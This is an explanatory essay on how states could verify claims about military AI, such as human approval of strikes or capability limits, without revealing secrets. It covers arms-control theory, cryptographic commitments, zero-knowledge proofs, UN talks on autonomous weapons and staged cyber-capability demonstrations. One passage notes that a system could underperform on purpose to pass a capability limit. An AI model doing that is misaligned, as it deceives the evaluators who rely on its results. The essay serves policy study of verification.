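# Verifying claims about military AI capabilities without disclosing them

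## What states want to prove and why proof can expose secrets

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state's claims are true or its promises kept. For military AI, such claims include that a human approves every strike, that no AI can launch a nuclear weapon, or that a system performs as well as its owner says. The state trying to prove its claim is called the prover, and the state or international body checking it is the verifier. Nuclear inspectors call them the host and the inspector. The central difficulty is that evidence good enough to convince a rival may also reveal how the system works and how to beat it. Governments had the same problem with nuclear warheads, chemical plants and surveillance flights, and many proposals for AI draw on what they learned.

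On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had reached an agreement on military AI at their meeting in Shenzhen the day before. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that the two presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. In the same interview, Bessent described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", which is much narrower, since most military decisions are not major operations.

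Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. According to China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase broad enough to cover a chatbot. Udinmwen noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Nobody has announced a way to check it. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

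Earlier statements have the same gap. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the line "AI must be kept under human control" from the Chinese account of the September 2026 summit in Washington. Lonergan also quotes the 2024 agreement in which both countries affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The September summit also produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Lonergan points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel includes verification or enforcement.

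### Why a state wants a rival to believe it

A government that truthfully says no AI can launch its missiles wants its rival to believe this, because a rival that fears a machine's mistake has a reason to strike early in a crisis. A government that wants to deter an attack needs its rival to believe that its AI systems work well. Negotiations also depend on credible claims, because neither side will accept a limit on autonomous weapons if it expects the other to ignore it. Even with no treaty in prospect, a credible denial can save both sides money and reduce their risk. If each wrongly thinks the other has handed targeting over to machines, each may decide that keeping humans in its own targeting decisions is too risky.

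An unsupported statement does little for any of these purposes, because a lying state can make it just as easily as an honest one. A state gains by saying that it keeps a human in charge, whether or not it does. Evidence should change a rival's opinion only to the extent that it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false, and an unsupported statement is about equally likely in either case.

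Verification deals with this by giving the verifier evidence that a lying state would struggle to produce. Confidence-building measures are more modest. Lonergan describes them as voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce opacity and help rivals communicate, and she counts the September arrangements among them. A hotline or an incident channel may stop a misunderstanding from growing, but it provides no evidence about what a drone's software does. A state can also make its claim believable by signalling, which means doing something that would harm it too much if the claim were false. For instance, a government that tears out the only data link between its AI systems and its missile launch circuits gives up something it would want to keep if it planned to automate a launch. The rival can judge this sacrifice without inspecting the system, but it has to know that the link was the only one and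 that nobody can secretly restore it.

### The tradeoff between transparency and security

States allow little inspection, even though it can make their claims credible and credibility is valuable to them. The standard account of why is *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019). States spent about 2.2 percent of the world's output on their militaries in 2016, and rivals that cut back equally could keep the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state can dispel that fear by allowing inspections, so its refusal to allow them still has to be explained.

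In their model the prover could arm in secret, and the verifier can either respond at a cost (by arming in turn, or by attacking) or offer better terms in return for restraint. A secret effort costs the prover *k* in each period and succeeds with probability λ. If the effort fails in that period, the verifier detects it with probability τ. While the prover stays closed, τ depends on what the verifier's own spies and satellites can see. Admitting inspectors raises it. The prover will refrain from secret cheating if

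δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. W is what the prover could expect from a conflict once newly armed, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ, a number below one, discounts the next period relative to the present. S, on the left, is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or war. The bracketed term is the probability that a prover who cheats loses this surplus, either because the new weapons become obvious to everyone or because the verifier detects the effort first. The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

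If inspectors could learn only whether the prover was arming, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the prover could raise τ as far as necessary at no risk to itself. This is the paper's least intuitive result and perhaps its most useful, since it shows that the whole problem comes from what else inspectors learn.

Real inspectors do learn other things. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also sees its fences, its guards and its radar. The more the prover opens, the better the verifier would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. That puts a ceiling on τ, the security requirement:

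1 + δW*ᵥ*(τ) − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V₀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W*ᵥ*(τ) is what the verifier could expect to gain from a conflict with a prover that has granted access to degree τ, and V₀ is the prover's value with no deal. The right-hand side is the total value the two sides can divide over time. The left-hand side is the value of the current period, which is 1, plus what each side could get by abandoning the deal afterwards. The verifier would do so by exploiting its access, and the prover by ending that access and arming openly. Only W*ᵥ*(τ) increases as the prover grants more access.

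An invented example shows how the two limits interact. Suppose a state is deterred from cheating only if the verifier has at least a 60 percent chance of catching it in each period, but any access that gives the verifier more than a 40 percent chance also reveals enough about air defences to make an attack attractive. No inspection scheme will then work, even though both states would prefer a deal to none. If a new design reveals less for the same chance of detection, and the upper limit rises to 70 percent, inspections with a detection chance between 60 and 70 percent become possible. Most techniques proposed for military AI are meant to raise that upper limit.

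How much inspection a state can accept depends on the state as well as on the weapon. A country loses little by admitting inspectors if its press already reports on its military and civilian firms own the relevant sites, but a secretive government whose army runs those sites loses much more. Coe and Vaynman interpret the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran this way. The deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where explosives testing had reportedly taken place.

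### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

A state that obstructs inspectors may be protecting something other than weapons, as Iraq was. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and full inspection would have shown the suspension. But inspections also threatened Saddam Hussein's security. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to search the palaces where he lived, and the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes was also in charge of protecting him. Iraq obstructed inspectors almost entirely at sites connected to his security. American officials wrongly concluded that it had weapons to hide, and this mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

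Other scholars have argued that no inspection could have proved the absence of weapons. Coe and Vaynman answer that the Iraq Survey Group did prove it, at modest cost, after the invasion. Saddam's government had fallen by then, which tends to support their theory that inspectors could have collected the evidence but Saddam could not safely have let them.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one "from one source or another". A factory making airliners, however, could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have tracked what it was making. Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material were so low that the First Lord of the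 Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British guarantee against Germany and might have lost faith in it if it had learned of the shortage. A state may therefore fear inspection because it is weaker than it looks. This matters for claims about AI performance, where some bluffing is likely.

The tradeoff eased during Cold War talks on intermediate-range missiles. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the Americans asked for access to a single production plant, where a sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted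 ones. Soviet leaders meanwhile decided that their generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength. These changes led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three contests account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. The cases are therefore large, but this does not mean that the tradeoff explains 40 percent of arming. Nor can three cases chosen for their variety establish how often the tradeoff is decisive. Still, the documents from Baghdad, London and Washington show officials worrying about this tradeoff, which is better evidence than a correlation alone.

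### Where AI falls

The theory doesn't predict which technologies will have a severe tradeoff. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) propose two variables that do, and test them on 24 military technologies. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use based on the technology's physical form, how it is made, where it is deployed, and how fast its owner could convert it. The second is integration, or how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, low distinguishability raises the minimum access a verifier needs, because the verifier has to look more closely, and high integration lowers the maximum access a state can safely allow, because inspection reveals more about the rest of its armed forces and economy.

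Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But the technology is not widely integrated into other military or civilian systems, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. States have therefore put up with very intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, in which they include drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space systems since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology has an arms control treaty, and states tried and failed to agree on a way of verifying it. The talks on anti-satellite weapons ran into both problems. Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the US Space Shuttle among the banned systems, because a spacecraft that can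 dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to wreck it. The Americans could not find a way to show that the Shuttle was harmless, and regarded inspection of their space systems as too revealing.

The table rates three objects on the two variables. The ratings for long-range rockets and drones come from Vaynman and Volpe. The data centre rating is based on their criteria, but they did not classify data centres.

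| Object | Can an outsider tell military from civilian use? | What else would an inspector learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Yes. Space rockets leave from large, well-known sites, and nobody puts them in hardened silos. | Little beyond the missile force itself. |
| Data centre | The building is easy to find, but its work is invisible from outside. | Potentially a great deal: commercial secrets, intelligence work and other military projects may share the machines. |
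| A drone's software | Hardly at all. Navigation and image recognition serve a crop survey as well as a strike. | How the drone finds targets and how to fool it, and perhaps the same for other weapons that use the same code. |

Limits on missiles were not always so easy to verify. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of ballistic missiles, but in the 1970s they agreed to limit them without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think that the rockets changed. In 1962 American intelligence could already identify the main Soviet space launch facilities but could not distinguish the space programme from the missile force, because both used the same boosters and facilities. That problem went away once missiles moved into silos. Both changes probably helped. The second explanation is discouraging for AI, because better sensors cannot detect a difference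 that isn't visible from the outside.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that limits on military AI face "insurmountable challenges" because a verifier would need access to a system's inner workings, which states will refuse. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead, since other states can observe it, though they would discover a violation only after the damage was done. This works better for some promises than for others. Breaking a rule against attacking hospitals leaves visible evidence, but a strike that a human approved may look the same afterwards as one that no human saw. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that checking a system requires looking inside it. Their conclusion would no longer follow if a verifier could get a reliable answer to one question about a system while seeing nothing else.

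### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can measure missiles, but neither method works on software. Two drones from the same production line may differ only in a software setting that determines whether the weapon waits for an operator, and a photograph would not show the difference.

Verifiers also can't count AI models the way they count missiles. Limits on missiles work partly because each missile has to come out of a factory, so a verifier who watches the factory gate can estimate the total. But an AI model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes at almost no cost, and an inspector who sees one copy deleted can't tell whether others remain.

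Software can also change after an inspection. Refitting a missile takes a workshop and leaves traces, but an operator can replace a drone's software over a cable or radio link soon after inspectors leave. A software inspection therefore establishes a fact about only one machine at one moment. To apply that finding to a later battle, the verifier needs a way to know that the software hasn't changed.

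### Fingerprints, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Computer scientists have tools for parts of this problem. One is a fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, a short code that a public formula computes from a file of any length. One common formula, SHA-256, produces a code written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to construct a second file with the same code. People who download software sometimes compute the fingerprint of the file they received and compare it with the one on the maker's website. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way. An inspector could likewise compare fingerprints taken in March and June to establish that a drone still holds the same file, without reading it. The fingerprints would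 not show whether the file was acceptable in March.

A plain fingerprint also hides short statements badly. If the hidden file says either "yes" or "no", a verifier can compute the code for each and see which one matches. A commitment prevents this. The prover adds a long random number to the statement, computes a code from the combination and publishes only the code. It can later reveal the statement and the number, and anyone can check them by recomputing the code. A sealed bid for a house works in much the same way, since the seller cannot read the bid before the opening and the bidder cannot change it after hearing the other offers.

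Sometimes a prover never wants to reveal the secret information, even later. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a woman has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her colour-blind friend. She wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is red. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million.

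The procedure has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof. It is complete, because a woman who can see the difference always answers correctly. It is sound, because a false claim fails except by a small chance, which the friend can make as small as he likes by adding rounds. It is also zero-knowledge, because the friend learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. He knew each time whether he had swapped the balls, so he could have written out the correct answers himself, and they cannot have taught him which ball is red. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge when the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of the exchange without the prover's help.

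With files instead of balls, a prover could in principle publish a commitment to a secret program and then prove a precise mathematical statement about the program without revealing it. But the friend in the example holds the balls himself, while a verifier of military AI holds only a code that stands for a file. Even a flawless proof about that file does not show whether a given drone is running it.

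## Writing a claim that another state can check

A verifier can check a statement only if some possible observation would contradict it. The pledge that "AI must be kept under human control" fails this test. Whatever a weapon does, its owner can claim that a human was in control, whether the programmer who wrote its software or the general who sent it into battle. Before anyone collects evidence, negotiators have to replace such a pledge with statements about particular systems over a particular period, and agree on what would show each statement to be false.

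### Five kinds of claim

Most claims about a military AI system belong to one of five kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Secret at risk | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system can do something: "Our interceptor can hit a manoeuvring missile." | A successful demonstration in conditions that the verifier helped to choose | How the system does it, and where its performance runs out | Repeated failure in the agreed conditions |
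| The system cannot do something: "This model cannot send a launch order." | A check of every route to the forbidden action, and attempts by skilled testers to bring it about | The design, and any weakness the testers find | A single success |
| Its capability is below a limit: "This software cannot steer more than 50 drones at once." | Test results, with evidence that the owner did not hold the system back | Its exact performance | A better result, whoever obtains it |
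| Its owner tested it in a stated way: "We ran 10,000 trials under radio jamming." | The test plan, dated results, and proof that the tested version is the one in service | The failures, and the kind of war the owner expects | Missing or altered results, or a different version in service |
| Its owner used it in a stated way: "An officer approved every strike in March." | Records made at the time, and an independent count of the strikes | Targets, tactics and the names of officers | One strike without an approval |

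How much a single observation can prove depends on whether the claim is that a system can do something or that it cannot. One interception goes a long way towards proving that a system can intercept missiles, while one miss may be bad luck. One launch order disproves the claim that a system cannot send one, but no number of failed attempts to make it send an order quite proves the claim.

A further problem with limits on capability is that the prover wants a low score. A weak system would do badly on the test, but so would a strong one whose owner had instructed it to underperform. The verifier can therefore learn little from a poor result without evidence that the system performed as well as it could.

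Claims about testing are easier to prove, but even a true one may be little evidence that a weapon works well. A government can truthfully say that it ran 10,000 trials of a weapon that failed half of them. Negotiators who cannot agree on what a weapon may do could settle for a rule about how its owner tests it, but that would be a large concession because the rule would not limit what the weapon may do.

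### Why absence is harder to prove

A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the example of nuclear weapons, where the established way to prove you have one is to detonate it. A state that wants to prove it lacks a capability has no comparable demonstration, and may need to provide a lot of evidence of different kinds.

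The claim that a certain drone cannot fire without approval is hard to check because it covers every situation the drone might meet, including those that no tester thought of. The claim that a country has no drone able to fire without approval is hard to check for a different reason, which is that it covers every drone the country owns, including any it has hidden. Inspectors can learn a lot about one drone by taking it apart, but this won't tell them whether the country has hidden others.

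A declaration is a state's formal statement of what it has, where those things are and what they do. Inspectors check whether it is correct, meaning everything in it is true, and whether it is complete, meaning it omits nothing it should contain. Suppose a government declares 40 military data centres and describes the work done in each. Inspectors visit all 40 and find every description accurate, so the declaration is correct. If the government has a 41st that it should have declared, the declaration is still incomplete, and more visits to the declared 40 may never reveal the missing one.

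Harack and colleagues describe three ways verifiers cope with this. They build the agreement around declared sites and objects, where the claims are concrete and limited in number. They search separately for omissions, partly to discourage them. They also track a resource that any violation would use up. If a state owns a million AI chips and can account for the work of 980,000, any hidden project has at most 20,000 to run on, plus whatever the state has made in secret. Secret production is also limited, because money and engineers committed to known factories are not available for hidden ones.

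This accounting works much less well for weapons software, because copying a targeting program takes almost no resources and the chips that run it in a drone may be mass-produced for other purposes.

### Rewriting the pledge on human involvement

The Shenzhen pledge was that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. It leaves open which decisions and systems count, what the human has to do, and what record would prove it. Taken literally, it applies to software that schedules fuel deliveries. Negotiators could replace it with one or more of these five statements:

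1. "From January 2027, no drone or missile on the attached list will strike a target that an officer has not approved." This settles which decisions and which systems count. It leaves out cyber attacks, weapons missing from the list, and software that picks the targets an officer gets to see. It also allows one officer to approve a thousand targets with a single keystroke.

2. "Before approving a target, the officer will view current sensor images of it and have at least one minute to refuse, and will approve no more than 20 targets an hour." This says what involvement means, and screen records could prove it. It leaves out whether the officer was thinking. An officer who has refused none of 5,000 suggestions may have excellent software or may have stopped looking.

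3. "No weapon on the list can fire until it receives a code from a device that an officer operates." This is a claim about design, so it also applies to strikes that have not happened yet. It leaves out who really operates the device, since another program might, and whether the weapon still has the same software a month after the inspection.

4. "A weapon that selects its own targets will do so only within limits that a commander has set on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and it cannot change those limits." The wording follows measures in a draft by a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) who meet under a UN arms convention, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It leaves out any human look at the actual target. If a family drives into the area an hour after the commander has set the limits, nobody has to notice.

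5. "Within a day of each strike, the state will publish a commitment to a record of who approved it, when, and with which software. Each year the verifier may choose 20 records to open." The commitment stops the state from rewriting a record after an accusation. It leaves out strikes that nobody recorded and records that were false from the start. The number of commitments would also reveal how many strikes the state was carrying out.

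The sample size in the last statement affects how likely the verifier is to find a false record. If 5 percent of a year's records were false, and the verifier could recognise a false one, opening 20 at random would give about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. Opening 60 would raise the chance to about 95 percent but expose three times as many operations.

A weapon that hunts tanks on its own for two hours inside a fixed area would comply with the statement on preset limits but violate the one requiring approval of each target. If one government adopted the first statement and another adopted the second, both could truthfully say that they had kept humans involved. The five statements together also do not cover everything the pledge appears to promise. An AI system that advises a general to begin an offensive may influence a far bigger decision than any single strike, but no weapon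 fires when the general takes the advice.

A government's own regulations are weak proof of its claims. Harack and colleagues note that a state can show its laws and even its enforcement of them, but would have great difficulty showing that it was not secretly acting against them. A published order that requires an officer's approval shows what the government wants others to see, but it does not rule out a classified order that suspends the requirement in wartime.

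Chinese and Western researchers have taken up the same task for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". It discusses three complementary approaches to verifying them, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

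For the rule that an officer approves each target, oversight might mean auditors reading a sample of records. A cryptographic proof might show that every record contains an approval, without revealing the record's other contents. Infrastructure might mean monitoring equipment in the communications network that registers each approval as it passes. The approaches would complement one another because a proof would not detect a false record in the right form, but an auditor might notice that the officer was on leave that day. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

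### What can stand in for capability

Nobody can count capability directly, so proposals often limit or track something easier to observe, most commonly chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition whose members would cap the size of AI training runs and track the chips they require. An article in War on the Rocks argues that monitoring computing resources is practical because data centres and their power supplies are visible, and an agreement could oblige their owners to produce usage logs.

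The number of chips is a rough measure of what a model can do, because better algorithms may get much more out of the same chips. The most powerful gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues, so a limit that ignores them leaves a gap. A developer might also split one large training run into a thousand small jobs, each below the threshold, though Harack and colleagues think random checks on small jobs would catch a major attempt. For weapons, a more basic problem is that a dangerous targeting program may be small and might never need a training run large enough to monitor.

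A verifier could instead track a model by its fingerprint, but a fingerprint is a poor guide to ability. An hour of extra training changes the fingerprint even if the model performs just as before. New instructions or a connection to a new sensor may let the same file do much more without changing its fingerprint.

For a pledge about human control, the functions a model can access may matter more than its general ability. A very capable model that can read radar data but has no connection to a launcher cannot launch anything by itself. A state could write its pledge as a list of permitted connections, which engineers could check. The list would not account for the model's influence on people, because a model that can only make recommendations still has great power if tired officers accept all of them.

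Records of use show what a system did, so they suit claims about past strikes. They give little evidence of what the system could have done, and they omit whatever its owner did not record. Even honest records can be hard to interpret. Harack and colleagues note that outsiders find it very difficult to tell what kind of work chips are doing, even when they have substantial data on the chips' use and nobody is trying to hide it.

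### Which agreements states could verify

Harack and colleagues rate six sample agreements by how well states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
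| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Sharing is politically limited because the sender must be willing to accept the risk of misuse. The ability to verify rules for weapons is rated "very limited" today, which is nominally better than the "no" given to data centres. But weapons have the worst prospects, since five years of work would make rules for data centres verifiable while barely helping with those for weapons.

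Under the data centre scheme, inspectors from both sides would examine the hardware and then monitor it continuously. Existing chip features or new network equipment would produce commitments to the data and code in use. A neutral data centre, built and guarded by both parties, would then check the underlying data against the rules without showing it to either side. The scheme requires hardware that stays where the monitors can watch it, but weapons move, and their owners depend on rivals not knowing where they are. Harack and colleagues attribute the low rating to this mixture of technical limits and political sensitivity, and expect regulation of weapons to remain politically difficult even with the most suitable methods.

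The data centre scheme is meant to avoid Vaynman and Volpe's objection to inspecting military AI by keeping the contents hidden from the verifier, but nobody has yet built the full scheme. The Oxford ratings are expert judgements, though they rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms will improve quickly and that treaties may have to cover very sensitive military uses. The poor rating for weapons concerns detailed regulation of how mobile devices behave. A cruder rule, such as one forbidding any connection between an AI system and a nuclear launcher, might be easier to verify.

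### The rules on autonomous weapons

No binding treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general laws of war apply to them, as the UN General Assembly affirmed in its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* of 1 December 2025. The main talks on new rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty whose five protocols each restrict one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

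The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) contains several of the kinds of claim described above. Under it, states should limit how long and how widely a weapon operates, ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission, and test it in realistic simulations. But each state would check its own compliance, and the draft has no clause on verification by anyone else. It calls for national legal reviews and "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents, and encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily, bearing in mind national security and commercial secrets.

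A later draft, from July 2026, went further on testing and record-keeping. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the draft's requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. Neither proposal concerns verification, but the second would make violations easier to recognise, because a tank remains a military objective, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a missile arrives.

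The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, their chair recorded before the adoption that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. This helps a verifier, who can test a system's capability but cannot inspect its designers' intentions. But it also makes it harder for a state to prove that it has no such weapons, because a drone with an autonomous mode would count even if its owner never switched that mode on.

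The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that commanders have identified and a category of targets within which the weapon itself decides what to attack. Letting the weapon choose within a category does not take it outside the definition. To apply this distinction to a real strike, a verifier would need the commander's order.

When the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report a week later, he listed the definition, the laws of war, human control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but not verification. His summary appears in a transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with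 Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the text good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations on an AI weapons treaty in 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). By the middle of the review conference in November, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Russia argued that existing law was enough, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

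The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and its members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

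The mandate leaves the content of the instrument open, so states could still add a verification clause. Two positions from September suggest that this would be hard. Russia said that each state should decide for itself what forms human control takes, which would leave a verifier with no common standard to apply. Turkey put on record that nothing in the experts' report should require anyone to share source code or training data. That would rule out the most direct way of inspecting a weapon's software, but would still allow a method that answers an agreed question without revealing the code.

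## Proving that a capability exists without showing how it works

A state can deter a rival by demonstrating that a weapon works, but if the weapon exploits a weakness the rival doesn't know it has, the demonstration may lead the rival to fix it. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long call such weapons clandestine capabilities. A way of disabling missiles through an error in their software, for example, may stop working once the enemy corrects the error, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has read about it. Green and Long (2017) write in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a state deters nobody if it keeps such a capability secret, will probably not be believed if it only claims to have one, and invites countermeasures if it demonstrates it.

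### When a state gains by revealing

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that a state can benefit from revealing a secret military capability, although scholars had mostly assumed that states always hide them. Revealing a capability is least risky when the state has other ways to do the same job and its rival would need years to develop a countermeasure. The state has most reason to hide a capability when neither is true.

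In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long applies the argument to American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the tracking gave the United States a warning of major war that it could hardly get elsewhere, and officials thought the Soviet Union could easily counter it, so they kept it secret until John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy revealed it. The Soviet Union then built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines close to home, where its own forces could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its tracking ability and was confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quiet submarines even if it knew it had to, so navy chiefs discussed the tracking openly in Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to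 climb. Long considers the disclosures fairly effective, though the official's remark is better evidence of American intentions than of the Soviet reaction.

Long thinks peacetime is the best time to reveal a capability. In a major war, a state will use it instead. In a crisis, revealing it may make the rival back down, but unless the state secures a lasting gain, the rival can fix its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later.

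A state may also be able to show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s by letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked while feeding them false information about its nature. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends that a navy do something similar with an anti-ship missile by revealing that it can hit ships from a certain distance while keeping the technical data secret.

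### Cyber and targeting systems

A capability that relies on a single software flaw is very fragile, since the rival may need to change only a few lines of code to remove it. An AI system that finds flaws is much more durable because it can look for another flaw after one is fixed. A state can therefore give up a few of the flaws it has found to prove that it has such a system. Fixes may also come slowly. By 2 November 2026, the American AI company Anthropic (2026) had told maintainers of open-source software about 5,087 flaws its models had found, and it knew of patches for only 629. A military that learned of a flaw in its own air defences would probably fix it faster.

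If a state reveals only that its software can find mobile missile launchers in satellite images, a rival could respond by moving its launchers more often. But to build good decoys, the rival would need to know whether the software detects heat, wheel tracks or something else, so the state could keep much of its advantage. Revealing the ability might still be unwise, because a government that believes it can no longer hide its nuclear missiles has a reason to fire them early.

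The rival will have some doubts about any proof it receives. People may have done the work, or the state may have bought the result. A single success may have been luck, or the best of hundreds of results. For deterrence, it may not matter who did the work, since a flaw that a spy bought gives the same access to a network. It does matter if the claim is about speed or volume, because a good model can perhaps find another flaw by next week, while a team that spent two years finding one can't.

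### Letting the rival set the task

In a staged demonstration of a cyber system, the verifier designs a small computer network that the prover has never seen and hides a secret phrase on its best-protected machine. The two sides agree on a time limit and a number of attempts. The prover's system then attacks the network and, if it succeeds, returns the phrase, which shows the verifier that the attack worked. A verifier who hosted the network could record every command and learn how the attack worked, so the network should run on neutral computers that both sides wipe afterwards.

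The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a similar test without the secrecy in May 2026. It used two simulated networks to test a new version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The model broke through one network in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

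Ten attempts are enough to rule out a fluke but give only a rough idea of reliability. If three of the ten succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. Thirty successes in a hundred would narrow the range to between 21 and 40 percent. But the prover may not want a rival to know its success rate so precisely, so it could ask a neutral referee to announce only whether the system had passed an agreed threshold.

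Because the verifier sets the task, the prover can't pick its best case, and it can't use flaws it bought earlier to attack software written for the test. It is harder to rule out that a hidden team of experts did the work. A short time limit helps, since Mythos Preview has written attacks in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). If the verifier asked for attacks on 50 different networks in the same afternoon, the prover would need about 50 teams of experts to fake the result.

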